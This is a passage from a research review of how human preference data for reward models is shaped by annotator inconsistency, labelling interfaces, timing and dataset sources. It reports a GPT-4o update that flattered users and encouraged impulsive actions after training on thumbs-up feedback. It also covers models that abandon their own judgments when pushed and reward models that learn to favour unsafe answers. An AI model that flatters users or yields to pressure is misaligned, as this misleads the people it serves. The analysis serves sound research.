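Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that annotators often don't hold the beliefs their labels express, though the studies above assume they do. They draw on sixty years of survey research, including a 1964 study in which people who were asked the same political questions months apart gave almost unrelated answers on several issues. Respondents who have no opinion often give one anyway, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Ghafouri and colleagues think annotators do the same, especially on questions about values.

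One taxonomy sorts preference labels into four categories. A non-attitude is a label from someone who has no preference. A constructed preference is one the annotator forms on the spot from whatever stands out. A measurement artifact comes from a failure of the task, for instance when the annotator misunderstands the scale or doesn't read the answer. A genuine preference reflects the annotator's own values or tastes, although these may not be fully settled.

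To tell the categories apart, they propose four consistency checks:

- Ask the same person the same question again later. Different answers suggest a non-attitude.
- Ask it in different words. Different answers suggest a constructed preference.
- Show the two answers in the opposite order. A changed choice suggests that the person is taking a shortcut.
- Compare the person's answers to different questions about the same value. A lack of any pattern suggests that there is no coherent view behind them.

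The PRISM dataset allows the first check, because some users happened to rate the same answer more than once. Ghafouri and colleagues found 683 cases in which one person had rated nearly identical material twice. In 136 of them, or 20%, the ratings differed by at least 15 points out of 100. For 44 of these, the prompt, the answer and the model were exactly the same. The researchers sorted the 44 by hand:

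| Category | Cases | Example | Ratings by one person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | A standard greeting in reply to "Hello" | 10, 50, 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 | A neutral reply on whether Kanye is a good role model | 87, 54 |
| Measurement artifact | 4 | A reply that only repeats the prompt | 47, 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled | 1 | A reply agreeing that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person | 63, 85 |

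The non-attitudes make up 57% of the 44 cases that the researchers picked for their inconsistent ratings, not 57% of all labels. In four fifths of the original 683, the two ratings were less than 15 points apart. The sorting also depended partly on the content, since the researchers assumed nobody has a real preference about a greeting.

The most striking figure is that the median PRISM annotator gave conflicting ratings to 56% of similar pairs. This figure seems to come from a much larger pool matched by prompt. PRISM users rate several answers to each opening prompt, so many of these conflicts are probably different ratings of different answers.

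For the second check, they used the PluriHarms ratings, which include three pairs of prompts they judged to be equivalent requests in different words. In 16.7% of cases, the same person's ratings of the two versions differed by more than 30 points. The gap was widest for two requests for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, which had average harm ratings of 79.6 and 64.7. One annotator rated them 100 and 0. Wording can therefore shift the average as well as add noise, so two batches that used different versions would get different ratings even from the same annotators.

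### What happens without the inconsistent annotators

Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing inconsistent annotators from PluriHarms would flip the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and shift the average rating by 13.2 points. But the 13.2 points are the difference between the average ratings of the more consistent half of the annotators and the less consistent half. Keeping only the more consistent half would shift the overall average by about 6.6 points.

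The flips come from a simulation that repeatedly drew five annotators and took their majority verdict. Compared with draws from all annotators, draws from only the consistent half changed the verdict for 17 prompts, and draws from only the inconsistent half changed it for 11. PluriHarms has 150 prompts, so 17 would be 11.3% and the two counts combined would be 18.7%. Some verdicts would also flip if the annotators were split at random, because Li and colleagues deliberately chose many borderline prompts, but the paper doesn't report how many.

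The way PluriHarms defines consistency is a bigger problem. For each person and each theme, such as child harm or privacy, it compares how much the ratings vary within the theme with how much they vary across random sets of prompts. But the prompts range from harmless to clearly harmful by design, so someone who rates every prompt about children at 95 will look more consistent than someone who rates the mild ones at 30 and the severe ones at 95. This could explain at least part of the finding that "consistent" annotators see more harm.

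It is also uncertain how much of this carries over to preference pairs. PRISM users rated answers one at a time, and PluriHarms has ratings of prompts without answers. An inconsistent rating changes a pair's label only if it reverses the order of the two answers.

Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model. The earlier *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) found that filtering its comparisons of summaries generally made the reward model less accurate. Leaving out the annotators who agreed least with others did not help either.

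### The pluralist reply

Li and colleagues read the same PluriHarms data differently. They see disagreement about harm as a sign that people hold different values, which safety systems should model instead of averaging away. Part of their case is that ratings vary with education, politics and experience, a pattern that random answers would not produce. They also found that models predicted people's ratings significantly better when adapted to each person's judgments.

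That evidence shows the ratings aren't pure noise, but a stable difference in how people use the scale would also produce both results. Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic and psychological traits barely predict who is inconsistent. The two findings are compatible, because traits can influence what people answer without influencing how consistently they answer.

Whether disagreement is a problem also depends on the annotators' role. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles: extending the designers' own judgment to new cases, providing evidence about some fact, and deciding with authority as representatives of the public. In the first role, a developer can treat disagreement as noise and overrule annotators who get it wrong. In the second, disagreement about whether an answer is true suggests that someone is mistaken, but disagreement about what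 a community finds offensive may be what the developer wants to measure. In the third, disagreement is expected, and high agreement is not a sign of quality.

For any given pair of answers, one observation would separate real disagreement from non-attitudes. The same people would have to choose again, after long enough to have forgotten their first choice. Suppose annotator $i$ picks answer A with probability $p_i$ each time. How much more often people agree with themselves than with each other is then

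$$\text{agreement with oneself} - \text{agreement with others} = 2\,\mathrm{Var}(p_i)$$

where the variance is taken across annotators. Say 60% of the labels favour A. If nobody has a view and everyone picks A with a 60% chance, two different people agree 52% of the time, and so do two choices by the same person. If 60 people in 100 firmly prefer A and 40 firmly prefer B, two different people still agree 52% of the time, but each person always agrees with their own earlier choice. With one label per person, the two cases look identical.

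Prompts labeled by many annotators, like those in Community Alignment, can be used to measure only how much people agree with each other. To measure how consistent each annotator is over time, Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5 to 8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items in between, which would add about 5 to 10% to the cost.

But a stable answer can still be an artifact. Someone who always picks the left-hand answer will pass a check that repeats the comparison in the same order, and fail only when the answers swap places. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that none of their checks would detect one annotator consistently taking "helpful" to mean "informative" while another takes it to mean "supportive".

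### What changes from week to week

Repeats would also show whether labels drift over time. Without them, the effect of time is hard to study, because developers rarely keep everything else the same as the date changes.

Meta collected human preferences for Llama 2, its family of language models, in weekly batches, and *Llama 2* (2023) includes statistics for each batch. Over the weeks, annotators rated more pairs as nearly equal and expressed fewer strong preferences. Meta attributes this to newer versions of the chatbot writing the answers in later batches, since two good answers are harder to tell apart.

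That is plausible, but the models and the annotators both changed over the same period, so their effects are hard to separate. Meta took on more annotators during the project, the existing ones gained experience, and the conversations got longer. Better models would shrink the true margins, and the reward model would be right to learn smaller ones. If annotators had instead become less careful, the margins would only look smaller, and the reward model would undervalue the differences between answers in the later batches. Having the later annotators relabel some pairs from the first weeks would help show which explanation is right.

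Meta checked its reward models against quality ratings from three reviewers per answer, and the models' scores generally rose with the ratings. But this tests only the finished reward model, so it can't show whether labels from different weeks meant the same thing.

In HH-RLHF, the date is confounded with the model that wrote the answers. Anthropic first collected comparisons of answers from its early assistant models. It then used a reward model to choose the best of several candidates for each answer shown to annotators, and finally used chatbots trained with RLHF, which it kept updating. The published data are divided by stage, but a difference between stages could come from the models, from changes in who was labelling, or from annotators learning on the job. Nobody outside Anthropic can separate these causes without annotator identities. Stage is also confounded with the labelling standard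 because all the published harmlessness comparisons come from the first stage, so early and late data can be compared only on helpfulness.

Similarly, Zhang and colleagues note that in a PRISM dataset conversation, the opening answers come from different models, while all later ones come from the model whose opening answer the user preferred. If people seem to judge differently later in a conversation, this may be because they are comparing two answers from the same model.

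### The head start on Reddit

In Stanford Human Preferences, a dataset built from Reddit, timing affects the label directly. Each pair consists of two comments on the same post, and the one with the higher score (roughly upvotes minus downvotes) is labelled as preferred. Earlier comments have more time to collect votes, and more people see them. If the label depended on votes alone, a reward model would learn to favour whatever is typical of people who reply quickly.

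The dataset's makers therefore kept only pairs in which the later comment had the higher score, so a head start can't explain why it won. Reddit records when each comment appeared, which makes this correction possible without estimating how much an early start raises a score.

The drawback is that the winner is now always the later comment, so timing and the label are completely confounded. Anything more common in later comments will predict the label, whether or not readers like it. A reward model could therefore give a higher score to the phrase "as others have said", as with "I hope this helps" in the earlier example with a good and a bad generator.

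## Does the labelling interface change what the model learns?

In most datasets, the labelling interface changes along with the annotators and the date, so comparing batches can't isolate its effect. Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) isolated it in *Annotation Sensitivity* by randomly assigning each of 917 people in the United States to one of five screen layouts. They recruited these annotators through Prolific, an online platform for paid research participants. Everyone read the same definitions and labelled up to 50 tweets for hate speech and offensive language, and a tweet could count as both. Three annotators labelled each of the 3,000 tweets in every layout.

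| Layout | Offensive language | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Both on one screen, tick all that apply | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all again for offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all again for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

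Annotators saw the same tweets and definitions and were randomly assigned a layout, so the layout caused the share of tweets labelled hate speech to vary from 26.8% to 33.5%. The reason is less clear. On the single screen, hate speech came first in the list, and some annotators may have ticked one box and moved on. Seeing both categories together may also have led people to distinguish too sharply between them. Annotators who went through their tweets twice, once for each category, marked fewer in the second pass, whichever category came second, perhaps because they were tired. Kern and colleagues did not test these explanations separately.

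The size of such effects is hard to predict. In an earlier experiment by members of the same team, annotators marked 46.6% of tweets as hate speech when that question came first and 39.3% when it came second. In the new experiment, which used two screens per tweet, the gap was only 1.4 points. Annotators' labels can also depend on the items they have just seen. *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) mentions an annotator who felt inclined to score texts as less subjective after several highly subjective ones in a row.

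Kern and colleagues then trained BERT, a small language model, separately on each layout's labels for 2,250 of the tweets. They tested every model on the other 750 tweets, using the labels from each layout in turn. The models did no better on labels from their own layout than on labels from the others. A model that had learned labelling patterns specific to its layout should have done best on that layout's labels.

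A likely reason is that the layouts mainly changed how readily people ticked a box, and had less effect on which tweets they found worst. The models' rankings of tweets support this. The chance that a model scored a tweet that annotators had labelled as hate speech higher than one they hadn't was between 79.4% and 80.6%, whichever layout had supplied its training data.

The layout did affect the models' predictions. On offensive language, agreement among the four models trained on the other layouts was 0.86 to 0.90, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Their agreement with the single-screen model was only 0.68 to 0.75. Part of that gap may be due to the single-screen model's lower rate of positive labels.

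These results concern the classification of single texts. In a preference pair, a general readiness to tick a box would cancel out, so the shift seen in hate speech labels may not occur there. But the experiment shows that changing the screen alone can change the labels, and that this change won't necessarily show up as a drop in accuracy on other layouts.

### Ratings or comparisons

People labelling preference data can either score answers one at a time, which lets each rater's strictness affect the scores, or choose between two. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) tested whether the two formats otherwise produce the same preferences, using 500 pairs of answers from Alpaca-7B, a small open chatbot. Thirteen crowdworkers rated the answers from 1 to 7, and thirteen others compared them side by side, with the option of a tie. The researchers combined three people's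 verdicts on each item and counted the higher-rated answer in a pair as the preferred one. The two formats disagreed on 59.4% of pairs.

In most of these disagreements, one format produced a tie and the other a winner, which happened in 45.0% of pairs. The two formats produced opposite winners in 14.2% of pairs and the same winner in 27.3%. Reward models usually train only on pairs with a winner, so the disagreement rate among pairs with a winner in both formats is more relevant, and it was about a third.

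The format can't be responsible for all of that disagreement, because different people did the rating and the comparing. Bansal and colleagues also had a fourth annotator make the same comparisons as the other three, and found 62.7% agreement, counting half a point when only one side called a tie. By the same count, ratings and comparisons agreed 63.1% of the time. Switching formats thus produced about as much disagreement as asking one more person in the same format. Two combined verdicts should agree more often than a combined verdict and a single person's, so the format probably had some effect, but 59.4% greatly overstates it.

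GPT-3.5-Turbo gave feedback in both formats on 42,000 comparisons, and the two sets of feedback disagreed on 58% of them. The annotator stayed the same, so the format must be the main cause. But the model scored most answers 5 or 6, and most disagreements again involved ties. The two formats produced opposite winners in 8.9% of comparisons.

Bansal and colleagues trained reward models on GPT-3.5-Turbo's feedback because they had too few human labels. Each reward model picked the best of 64 Alpaca answers to each of 553 new prompts, and people judged the picks against answers from DaVinci-003, another OpenAI model. The table shows how many percentage points each reward model added to the win rate of a randomly chosen Alpaca answer.

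| Reward model trained on | People judged by comparing | People judged by rating |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | +11.2 | +4.3 |
| Ratings | +5.3 | +5.0 |

Bansal and colleagues conclude that each evaluation format favours the reward model trained on data in the same format. The evidence is fairly strong for comparisons, but the difference for ratings is 0.7 points, which could easily be chance with 553 prompts. Even so, a developer who evaluated only by ratings would conclude that the format of the training data hardly matters, while one who evaluated by comparisons would see the reward model trained on comparisons gain twice as much as the other.

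### The question on the screen

Annotators can be asked different questions in two batches of data even when both batches use comparisons. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, studied this with a simple game in which a vehicle crosses a grid to reach a goal. Each move subtracts one point, a coin adds one, and the goal adds 50. The researchers taught all participants these values, which define the true reward, and then had them choose between pairs of short paths.

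People can sensibly choose between two partial paths in at least two ways. Suppose the vehicle starts five moves from the goal. After three moves, one path has picked up a coin but is now six moves away, while the other has gone straight ahead and is two moves away. Someone who counts the points so far prefers the coin path, which has scored −2 against −3 for the direct path, while someone who judges the decisions prefers the direct path, because it will finish with 45 points and the coin path with 42. An algorithm that learns the reward from these choices has to assume one of the two rules, and it can learn the wrong reward if people used the other.

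The neutral question was "Which path do you prefer?" Asking which path had "better immediate outcomes" moved people towards counting points, by a small but statistically significant amount. Asking which one reflected "better decision-making" had no significant effect on their choices. Rewards learned from answers to either of these questions led to near-optimal play more often than rewards learned from answers to the neutral one. These results are tentative because they come from nine people per question. In a version of the game with random teleports, a question designed to push people towards a third rule pushed them significantly towards judging decisions instead.

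Training annotators had a larger effect. Two groups of ten each learned to calculate one of the two quantities and practised using it. Both followed their rule much more closely than an untrained group. Even so, the learned reward improved only for the group that judged decisions, and got worse for the group that counted points. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute the decline to the difficulty of identifying the reward from choices made by counting points.

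Since everyone had learned the same values, the instructions changed only how people turned those values into choices. The two rules usually lead to the same choice when someone judges a single chatbot answer, so the finding is more relevant to comparisons of long conversations or multi-step tasks. Ghafouri and colleagues found wording effects in PluriHarms and also in a small survey, where about 13% of annotators gave inconsistent scores to the same content after minimal changes.

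### What annotators can look up

An interface also determines what annotators know about the answers. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes the family of reward models that includes the one used in *Rufus-Air*. Liu, Zeng and colleagues had the same annotators check three sets of preference pairs, with more help each time. They added each set to the training data of a reward model that averaged 71.0 points on a group of benchmarks.

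| What annotators had | Average score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation and two answers | 71.4 | +0.4 |
| Also notes by a language model on the task and on what a good answer needs | 72.1 | +1.1 |
| Also a detailed protocol, search engines and other language models | 74.2 | +3.2 |

The three sets contained different pairs, and reward models trained on the sets before the annotators had checked them already differed by up to 0.6 points. The gain of 0.4 could therefore be chance, and so could much of the step from 0.4 to 1.1, but the gain of 3.2 is too large to be chance.

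It is less clear what the reward model learned from the better-equipped annotators. The protocol required them to check factual claims with a search engine and to have code run before judging whether it was correct. Several benchmarks test whether a reward model picks the correct answer, so the gain may come mainly from more accurate labels. Some of it may also come from the language models that wrote the notes and advised the annotators, because those models' preferences could have influenced the labels.

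The result suggests that when a developer pools data, annotators' preferences may differ between batches. Annotators with a search engine can penalise a confident falsehood, but those without one may reward it for sounding authoritative. A reward model trained on both batches would then give correctness too little weight.

### Choices that people don't recognise

Some interfaces ask annotators to explain or confirm a choice, but this may not catch mistakes. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested how well people recognise their own choices by having 50 Prolific participants each compare 20 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF. After four of each participant's choices, the next page showed the answer they had rejected, under the heading "You selected this response as the better one", and asked them to justify it. Participants did not object to 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 let all four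 pass.

One participant had preferred an explanation of how Lucifer came to be associated with Venus, the morning star. Shown the other answer, which claims that Lucifer is a planet, the participant praised it as "specific and accurate". But such reversals were a minority:

| What the justification contained | Swaps | Share |
|---|---|---|
| An objection that this was not the chosen answer | 18 | 9.0% |
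| Points from the answer originally chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
| Points from the swapped-in answer | 42 | 21.0% |
| Only general praise | 71 | 35.5% |

In about a third of cases, people still gave reasons for their real choice, so they had either missed the swap or not bothered to object. In a questionnaire afterwards, nine participants who had never objected described the swap.

The 91% figure is not an error rate for preference labels, because the swap came after the choice, the page showed only one answer, and a real dataset would have kept the original label. The experiment does show that a justification step is a poor safeguard, since few annotators would report a software fault that reversed the labels. Wu cites a scoring bug in UltraFeedback that had changed the preferred answer in nearly half of all examples. People found it only by manual inspection, months after the dataset's release.

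Wu also ran a version of the test on 15 language models, since developers increasingly use them as annotators. When Wu calmly but falsely told the models that they had preferred the other answer, nine almost always corrected the mistake, and the rest accepted it in 4% to 33% of cases. The models could usually reread their own reasoning in the conversation. When the first reply contained only the choice, one model, DeepSeek-R1, accepted 51.7% of the false claims, up from 1.5%. When Wu described the models' choices correctly but argued for the other answer, the median model switched 91.4% of the time. If a pipeline asks a language model to reconsider its choice, the wording of the request can therefore change the label.

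### Why accuracy hardly moves when labels go wrong

Wu also measured how faulty labels affect a reward model by swapping the chosen and rejected answers in a random share of the 160,800 training pairs in HH-RLHF. Flipping 10% of labels at random has the same effect as a careless annotator guessing on 20% of pairs, and it shrinks the margin, the gap in reward between the two answers. A true margin of 1 falls to 0.78 with 10% of labels flipped and to 0.37 with 30%. The better answer still has the higher reward as long as fewer than half of the labels are flipped, so a reward model with enough data ranks the two correctly.

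Wu's results follow this pattern. The table gives the loss of accuracy on untouched test pairs for DeBERTa, a small language model with 86 million parameters.

| Labels flipped | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 points |
| 20% | 2.5 points |
| 30% | 4.5 points |
| 50% | 17.4 points |

The average margin shrank much faster. According to a fitted curve, it halved when 16% of labels were wrong, compared with 33% for Gemma-2-2B, which is 23 times as large. Individual judgments also changed more than accuracy did. With 10% of labels flipped, the reward model disagreed with the one trained on clean labels on 11% of test pairs but lost less than one point of accuracy.

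The effect of wrong labels depended heavily on which labels were wrong. When Wu reversed the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins, the reward model disagreed with one trained on clean labels on 40% of test pairs. Reversing the 30% with the largest margins produced only 23% disagreement. This matters for interfaces because layout presumably most influences annotators who see little difference between the answers.

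Scores also followed answer length more closely as the labels got worse. The correlation between the two rose from 0.16 with clean labels to 0.29 with 30% flipped. Wu gives 0.39 for 50%, but that is a rank correlation, which uses only the order of the scores. The ordinary correlation at 50% was 0.15. Labels at that level are random and can't systematically favour long answers, so the remaining link to length must come from the network's starting weights or from chance. The rise up to 30% is better evidence that a reward model relies more on length when the other signals in the data weaken.

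To see what this does to a chatbot's output, Wu used each reward model to choose among up to 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, then scored the chosen answers with the clean reward model. Choosing with the clean model raised this score by 0.335, and the gain shrank as more training labels were flipped, to about zero at 50%. But every reward model, including the one trained with 50% of labels flipped, gave its own picks higher scores when there were more answers to choose from. The highest of 64 numbers is normally larger than the highest of eight, even if the numbers are random, so a developer can't take a rising score from the model that chose the answers as evidence that the answers are getting better.

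The zero at 50% is unsurprising. Using the clean model as the judge favours whichever reward model most resembles it. Random flips also differ from interface effects, which skew labels in a consistent direction. Within one batch, test labels collected on the same screen would be skewed the same way, so accuracy could look even better than it does with random errors.

### Thumbs up in ChatGPT

In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, made it flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI completed the release on 25 April and began to withdraw it three days later.

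A thumbs-up differs from a hired annotator's label in several ways. It comes from the person who asked the question, who is often personally invested in the answer. It usually concerns a single answer with no alternative beside it, and only some users click. The user also gives it before knowing whether the advice was any good. OpenAI acknowledges that user feedback can favour agreeable answers, and wrote in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

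The thumbs data may not have been the only cause. The same update also changed how the model used its memory of earlier conversations and added fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but the company initially concluded that together the changes had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI has not published a comparison of otherwise identical models trained with and without the thumbs data, so outsiders can't tell how much it contributed.

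The checks before release had a weakness similar to that of testing a reward model on a slice of its own training data. OpenAI gave the new model to a small number of users and looked at thumbs clicks, side-by-side preferences and usage, and these users seemed to like it. If thumbs-up clicks reward flattery, a more flattering model will score well on them in training and in the test. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and relied on the users' reactions.

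## How do the sources of prompts and answers shape the recorded preferences?

A dataset can record a preference about a feature only if the answers people saw differed in that feature. Movva and colleagues call these differences the dataset's measurable preferences, and they call the ones that also predict which answer people preferred its expressed preferences.

The prompts and the models that write the answers determine which preferences the data can measure, before any labelling begins. They also affect which preferences people express, because people may like a feature in answers to one kind of prompt and dislike it in answers to another.

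### Finding features without a list of suspects

Researchers usually check preference data for features they already suspect, such as length or flattery. Movva and colleagues developed a method that doesn't require choosing features in advance. They convert each answer into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that represents its meaning, and subtract one answer's embedding from the other's. This removes much of what the two answers share.

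A sparse autoencoder, here a very small neural network, then learns to rebuild these differences from 32 numbers, only about four of which are nonzero for a typical pair. This restriction makes each number more likely to capture one recognisable difference, such as one answer using emojis. The number is positive if answer A has more of the feature and negative if answer B does.

To find out what a number stands for, Movva and colleagues show GPT-5 five pairs in which it is especially large and ask it to describe briefly how the two answers differ. A smaller model then reads 300 other pairs and judges which answer fits the description better. The correlation between these judgments and the number is the description's fidelity. The researchers drop any number whose correlation could be due to chance, which leaves about 20 of the 32 in a typical dataset. The average fidelity was a modest 0.33,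 so the descriptions are rough guides, and the researchers recommend reading the pairs too.

The labels come in only at the end. For each feature $j$, a logistic regression estimates how the feature's value $z_j$ relates to the chance that answer A wins:

$$P(A \text{ wins}) = \sigma(\alpha + \beta_j z_j + \gamma d)$$

Here $d$ is the difference in word count. Without it, a feature such as "gives examples" would get credit for making answers longer. The researchers convert $\beta_j$ into an average change in the predicted win rate, in percentage points.

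The features capture much of what a reward model can learn, but the share varies by dataset. Predictions from the features scored an average of 0.672 across five datasets, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.766 for a reward model trained on the full text. These predictions achieved 93% of the reward model's improvement over guessing on LMArena, a website where visitors vote between the answers of two chatbots, but only 30% on HH-RLHF. Some annotators in Community Alignment explained their choices in writing. A language model judged that 60% of these explanations matched at least one of the pair's active features, compared with 33% for randomly chosen inactive features.

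Besides these three datasets, Movva and colleagues analysed PRISM, Reddit votes from Stanford Human Preferences, the safety dataset PKU-SafeRLHF, and the Tulu 3 mixture. They removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and code, because embeddings are unlikely to capture correctness. The results therefore concern style, tone and values.

### Same instruction, different answers

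Annotators for the PRISM dataset and Community Alignment got the same instruction, but the features from the two datasets hardly overlap. In 23% of PRISM pairs, one answer is informative and the other only refuses or gives a brief acknowledgement. None of the 31 features from Community Alignment concerns refusals, and most are themes such as luxury, technology, community or sustainability.

Movva and colleagues think the contrast probably comes from how each dataset's answers were generated. The annotators' tastes can't explain it, because this part of the analysis doesn't use the labels, but the prompts might. Community Alignment used some prompts written in advance, and its annotators came from different countries.

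Zhang and colleagues kept the prompts fixed and varied the source of the answers. They paired the opening prompts of the PRISM dataset with answers from three sources: the original 21 models, a single Llama model sampled repeatedly in the usual way, and the same Llama model with the instruction "Generate four responses that represent diverse values." GPT-4o then labelled which answer in each pair better fitted a given value, such as tradition. The researchers trained Llama models on each set of labels and had GPT-4o compare them with the untrained originals.

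Models fine-tuned with either of the two ordinary sources won only about half of these comparisons, so they had learned almost nothing about the value. Those fine-tuned with the diverse answers won around 70 to 90%. Using 21 models instead of one did not help, because all 21 lean the same way. In a related test on everyday prompts, a set of four ordinary answers from one model included a traditional answer only 15% of the time on average, compared with 60% when the model had to write diverse answers.

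GPT-4o did both the labelling and the evaluation, so the win rates may overstate how much difference people would notice. But it did both for all three sources, so its quirks can't easily explain the gap between them. The result also fits the theory of Pukdee and colleagues, who show that larger margins make a score easier to learn. Two answers that hardly differ in a value have a small margin on it.

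The labels also differ in form. Verhoeven and colleagues point out that PRISM participants rated every answer from 1 to 100, while Community Alignment records only the best of four answers. Movva and colleagues used only the top and bottom answer of each set in PRISM, and only Reddit pairs in which the winner had at least twice as many upvotes. Selecting pairs this way probably makes effects look larger, so a change of 10 points in one dataset isn't strictly comparable with 10 points in another, and the direction of an effect is more informative than its size.

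### What wins in one dataset and loses in another

Some preferences appear nearly everywhere. People tend to choose direct, relevant answers, and they like lists and headings. In Community Alignment, narrative prose lowers the win rate by 48 points compared with lists.

Movva and colleagues looked for conflicts between preference datasets by choosing features general enough to occur in several of them. In 10,000 random pairs per dataset, they had a language model mark which answer showed more of each feature. LMArena voters and Reddit users both like flippant jokes, which count against an answer in HH-RLHF. LMArena voters also strongly favour an informal tone, but in the PRISM dataset informality counted against an answer and had the largest effect of any feature tested. Reddit users like answers that take a critical stance and stress harms, while Community Alignment annotators don't.

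These conflicts could come from the answers rather than the people judging them. Reddit's answers are comments by other users, while HH-RLHF's come from early chatbots, whose jokes may have been worse. Having both groups judge the same jokes would separate the two explanations.

The conflict over refusals matters more for safety. The table lists the most relevant feature from each dataset's own analysis.

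| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 points | 16% |
| PRISM | Informative, instead of refusing or replying briefly | +44 points | 23% |
| Tulu 3 mixture | Fulfils a request that violates content guidelines | +10 points | 15% |
| HH-RLHF | Engages with a violent or illegal request | −14 points | 9% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Fulfils a harmful request | −34 points | 27% |

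PRISM's refusals often concern contentious subjects like abortion, so its users could dislike them and still want a chatbot to refuse dangerous requests. LMArena and HH-RLHF, however, contradict each other. Movva and colleagues read the LMArena pairs with the highest values for refusal and found that chatbots had correctly declined toxic requests, but voters had chosen the answers that complied. Voters also preferred sexual content, and this preference remained after the researchers removed every pair with an explicit refusal.

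LMArena visitors write prompts because they want the result, and they vote for whichever answer they like. Many HH-RLHF annotators were trying to provoke bad behaviour, and in their part of the data the less harmful answer is recorded as the preferred one. The two datasets differ in prompt source, annotator pool and labelling standard all at once, so we can't tell from them which difference affects the recorded preferences most.

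Movva and colleagues stress that their regressions find correlations, so a feature may not have influenced anyone's choice. Each regression controls only for length, so a feature's measured effect can reflect something that accompanies it, such as which model wrote the answer. But they also note that a reward model can learn a feature that isn't causal. A correlation is therefore often enough to predict what the reward model will learn.

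### Why sustainability loses

Community Alignment contains an example of a misleading correlation. Answers that emphasise environmental sustainability lose 34 points of win rate, although 75% of the annotators place themselves in the political centre or on the left. These answers may have lost because they strayed from the question. One user wanted ideas for an elegant outfit and got a suggestion to rent or buy second-hand for the sake of the planet. Another asked how to build a website and got an answer that discussed the environmental impact of web hosting. Both users chose an answer that stayed on topic.

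The way the answers were made probably caused this. A model that has to express diverse values in several answers to a question about clothes will bring in values that have little to do with clothes. Other themes also lose, as we would expect if this explanation is right. Answers that emphasise community or technology lose about 20 points each, those with cultural or spiritual reflections lose 25, and those about luxury lose 10. Annotators' attitudes also seem to matter, because the penalty for sustainability varies significantly with their politics and country.

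These labels may all be correct, since the off-topic answer really was worse. The artifact arises if a reward model learns from them to penalize sustainability in general, because it will then also give a low score to a good answer to a question about reducing household emissions. Movva and colleagues raise this concern but do not test whether reward models make this mistake.

A reward model trained on HH-RLHF could similarly learn to penalise any admission of doubt. Answers that express uncertainty or deflect lose 14 points in that dataset, perhaps because many were unhelpful. The researchers cite earlier work which found that training on HH-RLHF makes models overconfident.

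### Flipping 1,000 labels

Movva and colleagues tested how the LMArena votes against refusals affect a reward model. They trained one on the LMArena data, starting from Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model, and evaluated it on the RewardBench 2 benchmark. It got 8.9% of the safety questions right, compared with the 25% expected from guessing, because it had learned to favour unsafe answers.

The researchers then ranked the pairs by how strongly they contrasted a refusal with an unsafe answer, and swapped the winner and loser in the top 1,000. A reward model trained on the altered data got 46.2% of the safety questions right. Its accuracy on the other parts of the benchmark, which include mathematics and instruction-following, did not change measurably. The data came from two LMArena releases that contain about 240,000 votes before filtering, so a small fraction of the labels determined how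 the reward model treated a whole class of requests.

The same votes also affect chatbot rankings. When Movva and colleagues recalculated LMArena's ratings with the 1,000 labels flipped, 16 of 30 models moved by at least 50 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro.

This experiment used only LMArena, so it doesn't measure what happens when a developer mixes datasets. But it does show that adding LMArena votes to a safety dataset is worse than adding noise, because the two sources favor opposite responses when one response is a refusal. The size of the effect would depend on how many such pairs came from each source, as with the two batches that disagreed about length. The reward model could also learn to tell the sources apart by their prompts. Many of the LMArena prompts in these pairs ask for stories, so a reward model trained on the mixture could learn to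 reward refusing a blunt question but granting the same request when it is framed as fiction.

Flipping the labels was also a decision about whose preferences should count. Movva and colleagues treat the votes for unsafe answers as misaligned for a general-purpose assistant, but the visitors who cast them may well have preferred those answers, and the data don't show that their votes were errors.

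### What goes into a mixture

Developers still routinely pool data from different sources. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) trains its reward model on 82,000 pairs, some from two public datasets, HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, and the rest generated by its developers. In the generated pairs, a stronger model wrote the bad answer and a weaker model wrote the good one, so the stronger model's style doesn't indicate the preferred answer. *EnGRICH* (2026) describes a set of 60,000 pairs covering general assistance, mathematics, code, safety, instruction-following and writing. Of these, 12,000 include critiques written by people, all from HelpSteer3.

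*When Data Is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) compares five public datasets that developers often use for direct preference optimization. A language model sorted the prompts by task.

| Dataset | Approximate size | Information seeking | Mathematics | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TuluDPO | 273,000 | 38.3% | 16.7% | 12.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 60,000 | 49.1% | 3.6% | 13.4% |
| Code-Preference-Pairs | 55,000 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
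| ORPO | 44,000 | 37.6% | 28.9% | 8.5% |
| HelpSteer2 | 11,000 | 50.8% | 3.3% | 5.2% |

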